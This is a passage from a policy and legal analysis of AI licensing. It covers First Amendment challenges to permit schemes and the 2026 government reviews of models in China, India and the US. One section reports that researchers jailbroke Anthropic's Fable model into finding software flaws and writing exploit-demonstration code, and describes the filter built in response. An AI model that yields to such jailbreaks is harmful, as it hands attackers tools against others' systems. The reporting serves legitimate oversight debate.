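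- S. 5616 includes a statement that new rules should not bar new entrants, but the statement doesn't bind anyone.

Conflict-of-interest rules deal with officials who hope for an industry job, but do little about officials who know less than the people they regulate. OpenAI wanted CAISI to work with frontier developers, academics and security agencies on ways to measure AI's ability to improve itself. Khan pointed out that the companies would then help design the tests they had to take, and that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill. She noted that binding rules normally require public notice, time for comments and a reasoned explanation for each change. These steps let a startup or a critic object before a large company's preferred test becomes law, but they slow the updates the regulator needs to keep pace with AI.

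The charge of protectionism is therefore strong against a scheme with a low threshold, subjective scores and no firm deadline, which fairly describes the Center's 2024 bill. It is much weaker against a scheme that covers only billion-dollar developers and publishes its tests in advance. Exemptions and subsidies would not help the developer of a high-concern open-weight model meet the 2024 bill's recall requirement.

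### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI's record often comes up in this argument because the company called for licensing early. As late as August 2024, *Certified Safe* cited Altman's written answers to senators as support for approval regulation.

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for the American lead. His 2023 proposal exempted every model then on sale, so it would have placed no burden on OpenAI at first, while an approval rule in 2025 could have delayed the company's next product.

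The June 2026 blueprint brought back mandatory testing without the license. CAISI would evaluate a model to recommend precautions, "not to approve or block deployments," and the developer would publish the findings and its response. Two days later, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman was urging lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and fund Commerce Department testing instead. In July, Lehane backed independent audits and incident reporting, but objected to both an "undefined federal process" and a patchwork of state laws. He argued that conflicting state rules would take money from safety work, especially at startups. Critics had made nearly the same argument against licensing.

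In September, OpenAI sounded more willing to accept restrictions. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted mandatory rules based on capabilities, with independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates." The next day, Euronews reported the change in position in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). A few days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that "pacing is not stopping," according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026). The company also endorsed a plan for third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

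"U-turn" fairly describes the change from OpenAI's position in May 2025, but in June its blueprint had already called for mandatory evaluations, audits and incident reporting. The gates might be new. If developers only have to complete a test to get through a gate, OpenAI was restating its blueprint, but if they need a good result, it had moved most of the way back to supporting licensing.

These changes leave open whether licensing would have protected OpenAI. If Altman had seen a license as a reliable way to keep out competitors, he would have had little reason to turn against it when the competition grew. But he might also have supported it in 2023 to look responsible, or because he expected to help write the rules. The leading companies also wanted different things. Khan noted that eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed testing modeled on the FAA's, in which the government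 could block or reverse a deployment.

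## Would a US licensing law survive a constitutional challenge?

A company that failed to get a license could sue, and its main argument would probably be that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill "abjectly unconstitutional" on those grounds (quoted by Mowshowitz). Case law supports him less than that phrase suggests. A requirement to get a license before training a model would probably survive. A requirement to get one before offering a model online might survive if officials had to decide quickly under clear rules. The outcome is hardest to predict for a requirement to get a license before publishing a model's weights.

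### Code, licenses and prior restraint

The objection is that computer code is speech, that requiring a license to publish speech is a prior restraint, and that courts presume prior restraints are invalid.

The best-known case on code began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition and told him he needed an export license to publish Snuffle. A federal district court sided with Bernstein. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, agreed that source code is speech when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, and it struck down the licensing rules. The panel did not extend this to object code, which only machines read. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its rules before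 the rehearing. Lawyers still cite *Bernstein*, but no court has to follow the withdrawn opinion.

Other courts have protected code less. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected but that judges should also consider what the code does. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

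The presumption against prior restraints goes back to *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop the New York Times from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. One justice wrote that the government would have had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." In 1979, a district court did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

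Those cases concerned orders not to publish. Courts apply a different test to licensing systems, from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's law but said states could still license films under certain conditions. A censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court and prove the case, any ban before the ruling had to be brief, and the ruling had to come promptly. Maryland rewrote its law and went on reviewing films until 1981. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a license because they dislike the applicant.

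### Permission to train

A court would probably treat a training license as a rule about conduct, because training is mostly arithmetic and a threshold such as 10^26 operations applies regardless of what the model will later write. If the court found some effect on speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Preventing catastrophes should easily meet the first part of that test.

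Developers would reply that the government can't get around the First Amendment by regulating the tools of speech. At a Capitol Hill panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of the tech trade group NetChoice compared restrictions on language models to a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper, which would be unconstitutional. Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that engineers choose which texts to train on and how much weight to give them, much as an editor compiles an anthology. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expressive even when algorithms do the curating. On this view, laws aimed at the size or design of language models face strict scrutiny, so they must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

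That is a good objection to a rule about which books a model may learn from, but a much weaker one to the Center's training permit, which mainly concerned forecasts, compute limits and security. A law that banned researchers from publishing their training methods would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms people write, and that classifying AI research would face the demanding Pentagon Papers standard.

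### Permission to publish weights

Publishing a model's weights is closest to what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. But the law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes or can read them. On their account, a safety law would restrict weights because of what they do rather than any ideas they convey. Mark and Scher likewise compare weights to object code.

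Paradis answers that nobody can read the etchings on a CD either, and that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would present the world differently from one trained on MSNBC's. This is a fair reply to the claim that speech has to be readable, but it doesn't address function, since some models can break into a hospital's network and a recording of a song can't.

A recent appeals ruling makes the function of code more important in deciding whether the First Amendment protects it. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to people in the state who aren't registered or licensed gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that purely functional code "with no actual or intended expressive use" falls outside the First Amendment. The company lost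 because it hadn't described its files in enough detail for the judges to tell whether their code was purely functional.

The ruling would help a government defend a license for weights, but developers could also use it to argue their side. A laboratory that publishes weights so that other scientists can study how the model works has a more plausible expressive purpose than a distributor of gun files. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take it, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree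 about when the First Amendment covers code. The decision binds federal courts in only a few eastern states, and most frontier developers are in California.

### Permission to offer a model online

A chatbot's answers look much more like speech than its weights do. Even if a machine has no right to speak, its users may have a right to read its output. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, regardless of the senders' rights. At the Capitol Hill panel, Barthold said that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights but that Americans have a right to read him. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center was more cautious, saying that some of the choices developers make are expressive but many are not.

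Courts have barely begun to consider whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character Technologies by the mother of a boy who killed himself after using its chatbot. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage," but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free speech group, calls her analysis cursory and notes that the company had no automatic right to appeal immediately. OpenAI has raised a similar defense against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield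 OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

These lawsuits seek damages after a death, so they bear only indirectly on licensing. A judge might allow a jury to punish a company for harmful output and still refuse to let an official block a chatbot that millions of people want to use.

Much would depend on what the license tested. If it tested whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen, a judge could call the requirement content-based and apply strict scrutiny, because the test concerns what the model writes. Testing whether a model can take over a computer network concerns what it does instead. Mark and Scher think the government could satisfy even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban people from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack.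 Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, adds newer precedents, including *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Court accepted national security reasons for forcing TikTok's sale or closure. A license that depended on a model's politics would almost certainly fail. Salib and his coauthors, who think most safety rules are constitutional, agree that courts would rightly strike down a ban on AI systems that criticize the government.

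Critics of licensing had warned that perhaps no developer of a highly capable model could meet the standard. Lawfare's contributors did not think this alone would make a law unconstitutional. They compared such a law to a ban on fires during a drought, which is valid even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. They made an exception for a regulator that deliberately set the standard impossibly high or rejected applications without reading them.

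### Who has to prove what in court

Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation is constitutional, even if the First Amendment covers AI, because a well-designed process supplies the necessary safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI. On its page for the paper (Mark 2025, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*), the institute says the subject lies outside its team's expertise and calls the analysis a starting point.

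The paper discusses the last safeguard on its list too briefly. Licensing requires the developer to prove safety, but *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government. Under a licensing law, an agency could refuse a license to the company whose trial with 40 amateurs was inconclusive. If *Freedman* applied in full, the agency would have to prove in court that the model was dangerous, which the same trial couldn't establish.

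Later cases give the government an argument that a licensing law need not follow all the *Freedman* procedures. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses, three justices wrote that the city did not have to start the lawsuit or carry the burden of proof, because it wasn't judging the content of speech and the applicants had a strong incentive to sue. A developer with a $100 million model would have that incentive too, but an AI regulator would be examining what the model writes. The opinion also lacked a majority. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that content-neutral permit systems don't need the *Freedman* procedures, though they still need adequate standards and effective review by a court.

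Duffield is right that a permit would be a prior restraint if the model counts as speech. But that doesn't settle whether the law is valid, and his remark doesn't distinguish a permit for a data center from a permit for a chatbot. A workable law could require the developer to prove safety to the agency, and the agency to justify any refusal in court. For the 40-amateur trial, the agency would have to defend its ten-point standard and show that the trial didn't meet it, which it could probably do.

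### How the 2024 bills compare

| Safeguard | Center for AI Policy's bill | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Agency writes the scoring rules, and reputation counts | Office writes the rubrics, and may ban only "insufficiently mitigated" risks |
| Deadline | 60 days per permit, but a late panel still blocks the company | 90 days per review, with release apparently legal in the meantime |
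| Stated reasons | Brief grounds for refusal, under general administrative law | An explanation of any prohibition |
| Appeal | A board, then the courts | The Secretary of Commerce, then presumably the courts |
| Burden of proof | On the developer | Mostly on the government |

The Supreme Court gave one indication of what "prompt" means in 1971. To save a law on obscene imports, it read into the law a limit of 14 days for the government to go to court after a seizure and another 60 days for the court to decide. A single permit decision would come close to those limits, but four in a row would take much longer. A deadline that a panel can miss without consequence is also risky. In *Bernstein*, the encryption rules had a 90-day limit that stopped applying once officials referred an application to the president, and the Ninth Circuit panel counted this against the rules.

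S. 5616 apparently doesn't make developers wait for a decision, which makes it less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge but weaker as a safety law. If the Commerce Department made them wait, the bill would lose some of its constitutional advantage.

The appeals that Mowshowitz disliked made the Center's bill much harder to strike down. Replacing its scores with the hard requirements he wanted would have made it easier to defend. The reputation score is probably the bill's weakest point, because the Court has repeatedly rejected licensing laws that leave officials free to favor or punish applicants.

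### Can Congress leave the criteria to an agency?

Both bills left officials to write the decisive criteria. Congress may delegate this if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient, and the Supreme Court kept it in June 2025 when it upheld a telecommunications subsidy program in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. An instruction to reduce major security risks from AI would probably pass. The First Amendment requires more precision, but the agency could provide it by publishing specific rules before deciding its first application.

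Two other decisions have narrowed agencies' power. One of them, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that this applies to AI licensing, and they find that no existing agency has the necessary authority. (The export controls of June 2026, which the Center for American Progress called de facto licensing, rest on other powers.) The Center's bill addressed this problem by stating that Congress intended to delegate the authority and that courts should interpret the law broadly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September 2026, which would also create a statutory power to block models.

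*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear law, but courts must still respect a power that Congress has expressly delegated. Under the Center's bill, the agency could therefore change its tier thresholds with some confidence. But a judge would decide what the unclear phrase "accessible to users in the United States" means in S. 5616.

Rulemaking also takes time. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a significant draft rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take up to 90 more. A change to the scoring rules could therefore take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write it and answer the comments. OpenAI released about three flagship models in that many months in 2026. The agency would also have to explain each change well enough to show that it wasn't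 arbitrary. Congress could waive some of these steps, and courts sometimes excuse an agency that has good cause to hurry.

### The severability clause

Most large laws include a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. The Center's version states that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It keeps the remainder in force "except in so far as this would be counterproductive" for reducing major security risks. It also directs courts to amend a provision rather than strike it in a way that leaves the law ineffective. The amended provision should reduce those risks "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution."

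The clause expressly accepts constitutional limits, so the policy analyst Matt Mittelsteadt's reading of it as nearly a claim that AI is too scary for the Constitution to apply is unfair. Mowshowitz disliked the clause at first but changed his mind. He pointed out that it preserves less of the law than a standard clause would, because a court could strike down additional provisions if leaving them in force would increase the danger. He also liked letting judges repair a defective provision to match what Congress wanted, though he wasn't sure this was legal.

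Judges can read an ambiguous law narrowly or remove an invalid part, but they regularly refuse to write new legislation. If a court objected to the reputation score, it could delete that factor and keep the others. If it objected that the law sets no consequence when a panel decides late, it would have to choose between automatic approval, automatic refusal and a right to sue. In the 1971 imports case, the Court was willing to add deadlines because the record showed that Congress had wanted quick decisions. The only instruction in the Center's clause is to reduce risk as far as the Constitution allows, which doesn't specify how long a company should have to wait.

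## What happened when governments did review models before release?

Congress never enacted a licensing requirement, but three governments have required, or tried to require, developers to get permission before offering a model to the public. China has required this permission since August 2023, and India demanded it for two weeks in March 2024. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to get an export license for two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. In August, it completed a voluntary review framework, which it has kept secret.

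| | China's 2023 rules | India's first advisory | US order against Anthropic | US review framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the criteria public? | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Who decides? | The internet regulator | "The Government of India" | The Commerce Department | The director of the National Security Agency picks the models, and several officials review them |
| Is there a deadline? | For the paperwork only | No | No | 30 days for the government's review |
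| Does the developer get reasons? | Not reliably | No provision for them | None in the order | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" |
| Can it appeal? | Not under these rules | No | It could apply for a license, with little court review | The executive order behind it creates no enforceable rights |

### China's test for chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim rules on generative AI in July 2023. Since August 15 of that year, a company has needed a security assessment and an accepted filing before it offers the public a service that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, a category that includes almost any general chatbot. In practice, officials question the model themselves and the company waits for them to accept the filing, so the filing is a deployment license rather than a simple registration. The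 rules don't cover models that a company only trains, uses in-house or offers abroad.

A technical standard from February 2024 listed 31 risks, in five groups, that applicants should test for. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values," such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company samples at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more. To pass, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, which prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

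These pass marks are far too loose for severe risks. If a model answered a random 5% of forbidden requests, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 tries. The standard listed weapons, malware and self-replication as longer-term dangers but set no pass mark for them. The company whose trial of 40 amateurs was inconclusive could probably have launched its model in China without being asked about pathogens.

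Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on August 31, 2023, sixteen days after the rules took effect. By the regulator's count, 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. The regulator publishes its approvals but not its refusals, so outsiders can't work out how often it refuses.

In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. Although the standard was published, an employee of one AI company said it had failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked its peers what to change, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the system as a government veto over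 which AI products people can use and what those products may output, and warns that US government review could come to resemble it.

### India's two weeks

On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label the models' output as possibly wrong and report within 15 days on what they had done. The advisory followed a February incident in which a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister, said the answer broke Indian law.

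The ministry didn't define "under-testing" or explain how to apply, what evidence to send or when to expect an answer. Every chatbot of 2024 was unreliable, so a cautious lawyer would have told every developer to apply. Founders and investors objected loudly. On March 4 Chandrasekhar said the requirement was meant for large platforms, not startups, and described permission as a kind of insurance against lawsuits from users. Lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to impose the requirement.

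On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and kept the labels. The episode was too short to show how Indian officials would have judged an application, but it does show that a demand for permission has little force without a statute or a definition behind it. The protests were partly about that vagueness, so we can't tell from them whether a narrow license for a handful of frontier developers would have met the same resistance.

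### The June 2 order

President Trump began his second term by ordering officials to end his predecessor's AI rules. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the later shift toward caution partly to evidence that advanced models were getting around their guardrails, and partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It also cites a quarrel with the company. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and the department declared the company a "supply chain risk." A federal judge found that this designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

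Trump signed the executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It calls for a review in three steps:

1. The government develops classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models."
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners."
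3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get access to a model, not when the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that access could stay restricted to that group indefinitely if the developer agreed.

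The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." That sentence came out of a dispute in which some opponents feared that a voluntary review would become a license requirement. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts that the White House canceled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

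The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the administration's aims as strengthening cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. The classified tests cover only cyber abilities, so the NSA, like China's regulator, would have had no particular reason to ask about the 40 amateurs.

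CAISI, a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department, and its predecessor had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by agreement since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, when CAISI reported more than 40 completed assessments. The order gave the decision about covered models to the NSA. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order.

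Tillipman agrees that test questions must stay secret, since developers would otherwise train their models to pass. But she argues that the government could publish its method, keep the threat details in a classified annex, and let accredited outsiders do some of the testing. That seems right, since developers can know what counts as failing without seeing the questions.

### Nineteen days without Fable

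On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, "until further notice," and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times. The ban applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

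The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Officials and their allies supplied reasons through the press instead, and the reasons don't fit together well:

- Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had found a "jailbreak," a way around Fable's safeguards, that made a working cyber weapon possible. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both sides' versions).
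- A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said its conduct had destroyed trust, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
- Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defenses, perhaps for a few weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays that remark from Axios.
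- Some people blamed Anthropic for giving a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without White House permission, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Each reason requires a different remedy. Anthropic could fix a safeguard, but it couldn't make the government patch its computers faster. A company applying for the license would not have known which of these concerns it had to address.

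The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had prompted Fable into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, into writing code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models produced the same demonstration, including the company's small, older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), released on the night of the order, argued that if models were generally withdrawn over such narrow jailbreaks, no frontier developer could release anything.

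Anthropic was testing its own product and had a great deal of money at stake. Matching results on one demonstration show that Amazon's example wasn't new, but they don't rule out that the same trick could have led to something worse. Still, Anthropic described its tests and named the models it used, while the administration's case rested on officials' remarks. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

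The two sides negotiated an end to the dispute. Their technical staff met on June 15. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos for some American organizations. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to DW, Reuters saw a letter in which he tied the decision to Anthropic's promises, such as looking for security risks proactively. Fable became available again on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

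No government official publicly explained why 99% was enough. Anthropic said the remaining cases wouldn't help an attacker much. It has since begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily someone could find them. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. A regulator with such a scale could have told Anthropic on June 12 what score was too high.

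### Was using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a license to export something. The department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

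The legal theory was strained. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreigner. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable users get answers to their questions without seeing the weights or the code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

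The government could reply that a rival laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access may gradually leak the technology. Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that an answer containing the information needed to build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. He found the legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

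These arguments were unlikely to help Anthropic in time. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the controls ended a week later.

### Twenty approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it announced the model on June 26. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but instead it could offer the model to only around 20 companies, each with the government's approval (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI judged that the most powerful version was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell short of the "critical" level in the company's safety policy.

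OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request and did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman told employees much the same in a memo and had discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch. The company said it cooperated because that looked like the quickest way to a broad release. It may have been right, since the administration approved the broad release on July 8, twelve days after the limited launch.

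Until then, one could read the Anthropic order as part of a feud, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated it. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the treatment of GPT-5.6 showed the administration was not singling out one company. That treatment weakens the feud explanation but doesn't disprove it, because OpenAI got a request in advance and a partial launch, while Anthropic got an order that shut down a product already on sale.

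### The August framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. They finished on time, and on August 4 officials went through the framework with invited companies. The administration didn't publish the framework, which was unclassified, though the order had classified the tests and the threshold for covered models. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government had no duty to "broadcast" material merely because it was unclassified. According to Forlini (2026) in Fortune, only the companies that might take part would know the details.

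According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Several officials conduct the review, with no single office in charge. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

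That last rule covers theft and internal use, the two dangers that made Anderljung and colleagues want a license for development as well as release. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for public release, so a developer could use a model in-house for months and restrict its staff only for the final 30 days.

The framework's exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. A check before release matters most for these models because the government can't recall published weights, whereas it could have Fable switched off. The exclusion spares open developers a process they could hardly pass, and the administration may have judged that worth the risk.

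*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on September 10. That month the two sides reached an agreement on key documents, but the administration declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

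Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 records it found, which total 60 pages. They include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. Protect Democracy had also asked which laws authorized the framework. The government withheld all the records. It withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, which seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August.

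### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. The administration sets the standards, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they may launch. Other developers watched Anthropic lose its newest product overnight, so they are unlikely to treat a request as optional. Transformer's article agrees that Washington has created a licensing regime, and calls it the worst kind because it is arbitrary and acts after release.

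Tillipman describes how federal purchasing could also make the government's review a requirement in practice. An agency buying AI services could give bidders extra credit if their models had been reviewed, and later refuse bidders whose models hadn't. Contractors would then demand the same of their suppliers, until even a developer that had never signed a federal contract needed the review to keep its customers. Security checks on cloud services followed a similar path. They began as guidance, became a practical condition of selling to the government and were later written into statute.

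There are reasonable arguments that Trump's order did not create a licensing system. It explicitly disclaims licensing, and Anthropic launched Fable a week after he signed it, with extensive government testing but no formal permission. The Brennan Center thought developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections after the 30 days, though they might face repercussions. Just Security argued before the Anthropic order that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit that had no plausible basis in statute. The framework also excludes open models and, according to Axios' sources, probably many less advanced developers.

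A review is better judged by whether developers can proceed without a government reply than by what either side calls it. From June 12 to June 30, Fable and Mythos needed the government's approval. That was a license in the full sense, and Lutnick used that word in his letter. GPT-5.6 did not legally need approval, but OpenAI waited anyway. Models submitted under the August framework also seem not to need it, though outsiders can't check the text. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of June 2026. Whether it still fits depends on how the administration treats the first developer that ignores a request, and on what the framework contains.

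### Demand, speed and arbitrary power

China, India and the United States have little in common politically, but all three turned to requiring permission before release. The American case is the most striking because this administration had promised to do the opposite. That suggests demand for review can arise even when advocates of licensing haven't won the argument. A sufficiently alarming model can create it within weeks. Only the American reviews concerned severe harm, and the reported worries were mainly about hacking. China's regulator mostly tests for unacceptable content, much of it political, and India's ministry acted after a chatbot offended the government.

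American developers objected more to how the government conducted reviews than to review itself. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the June 2 order. Even in its statement about the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute.

The reviews were also fairly quick. China approved its first chatbots within about two weeks, though at least one later applicant needed months. GPT-5.6 went from limited to general release in 12 days, after a month of previews. OpenAI then released two more flagship models by mid-November, so the August framework evidently didn't stop the company, whether or not it took part. A serious license would probably take at least this long. Chinese officials can put standard questions to a chatbot in batches, and Washington had very few models to review. There is no sign that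 any of the three governments asked for a full safety case, which might take months to review.

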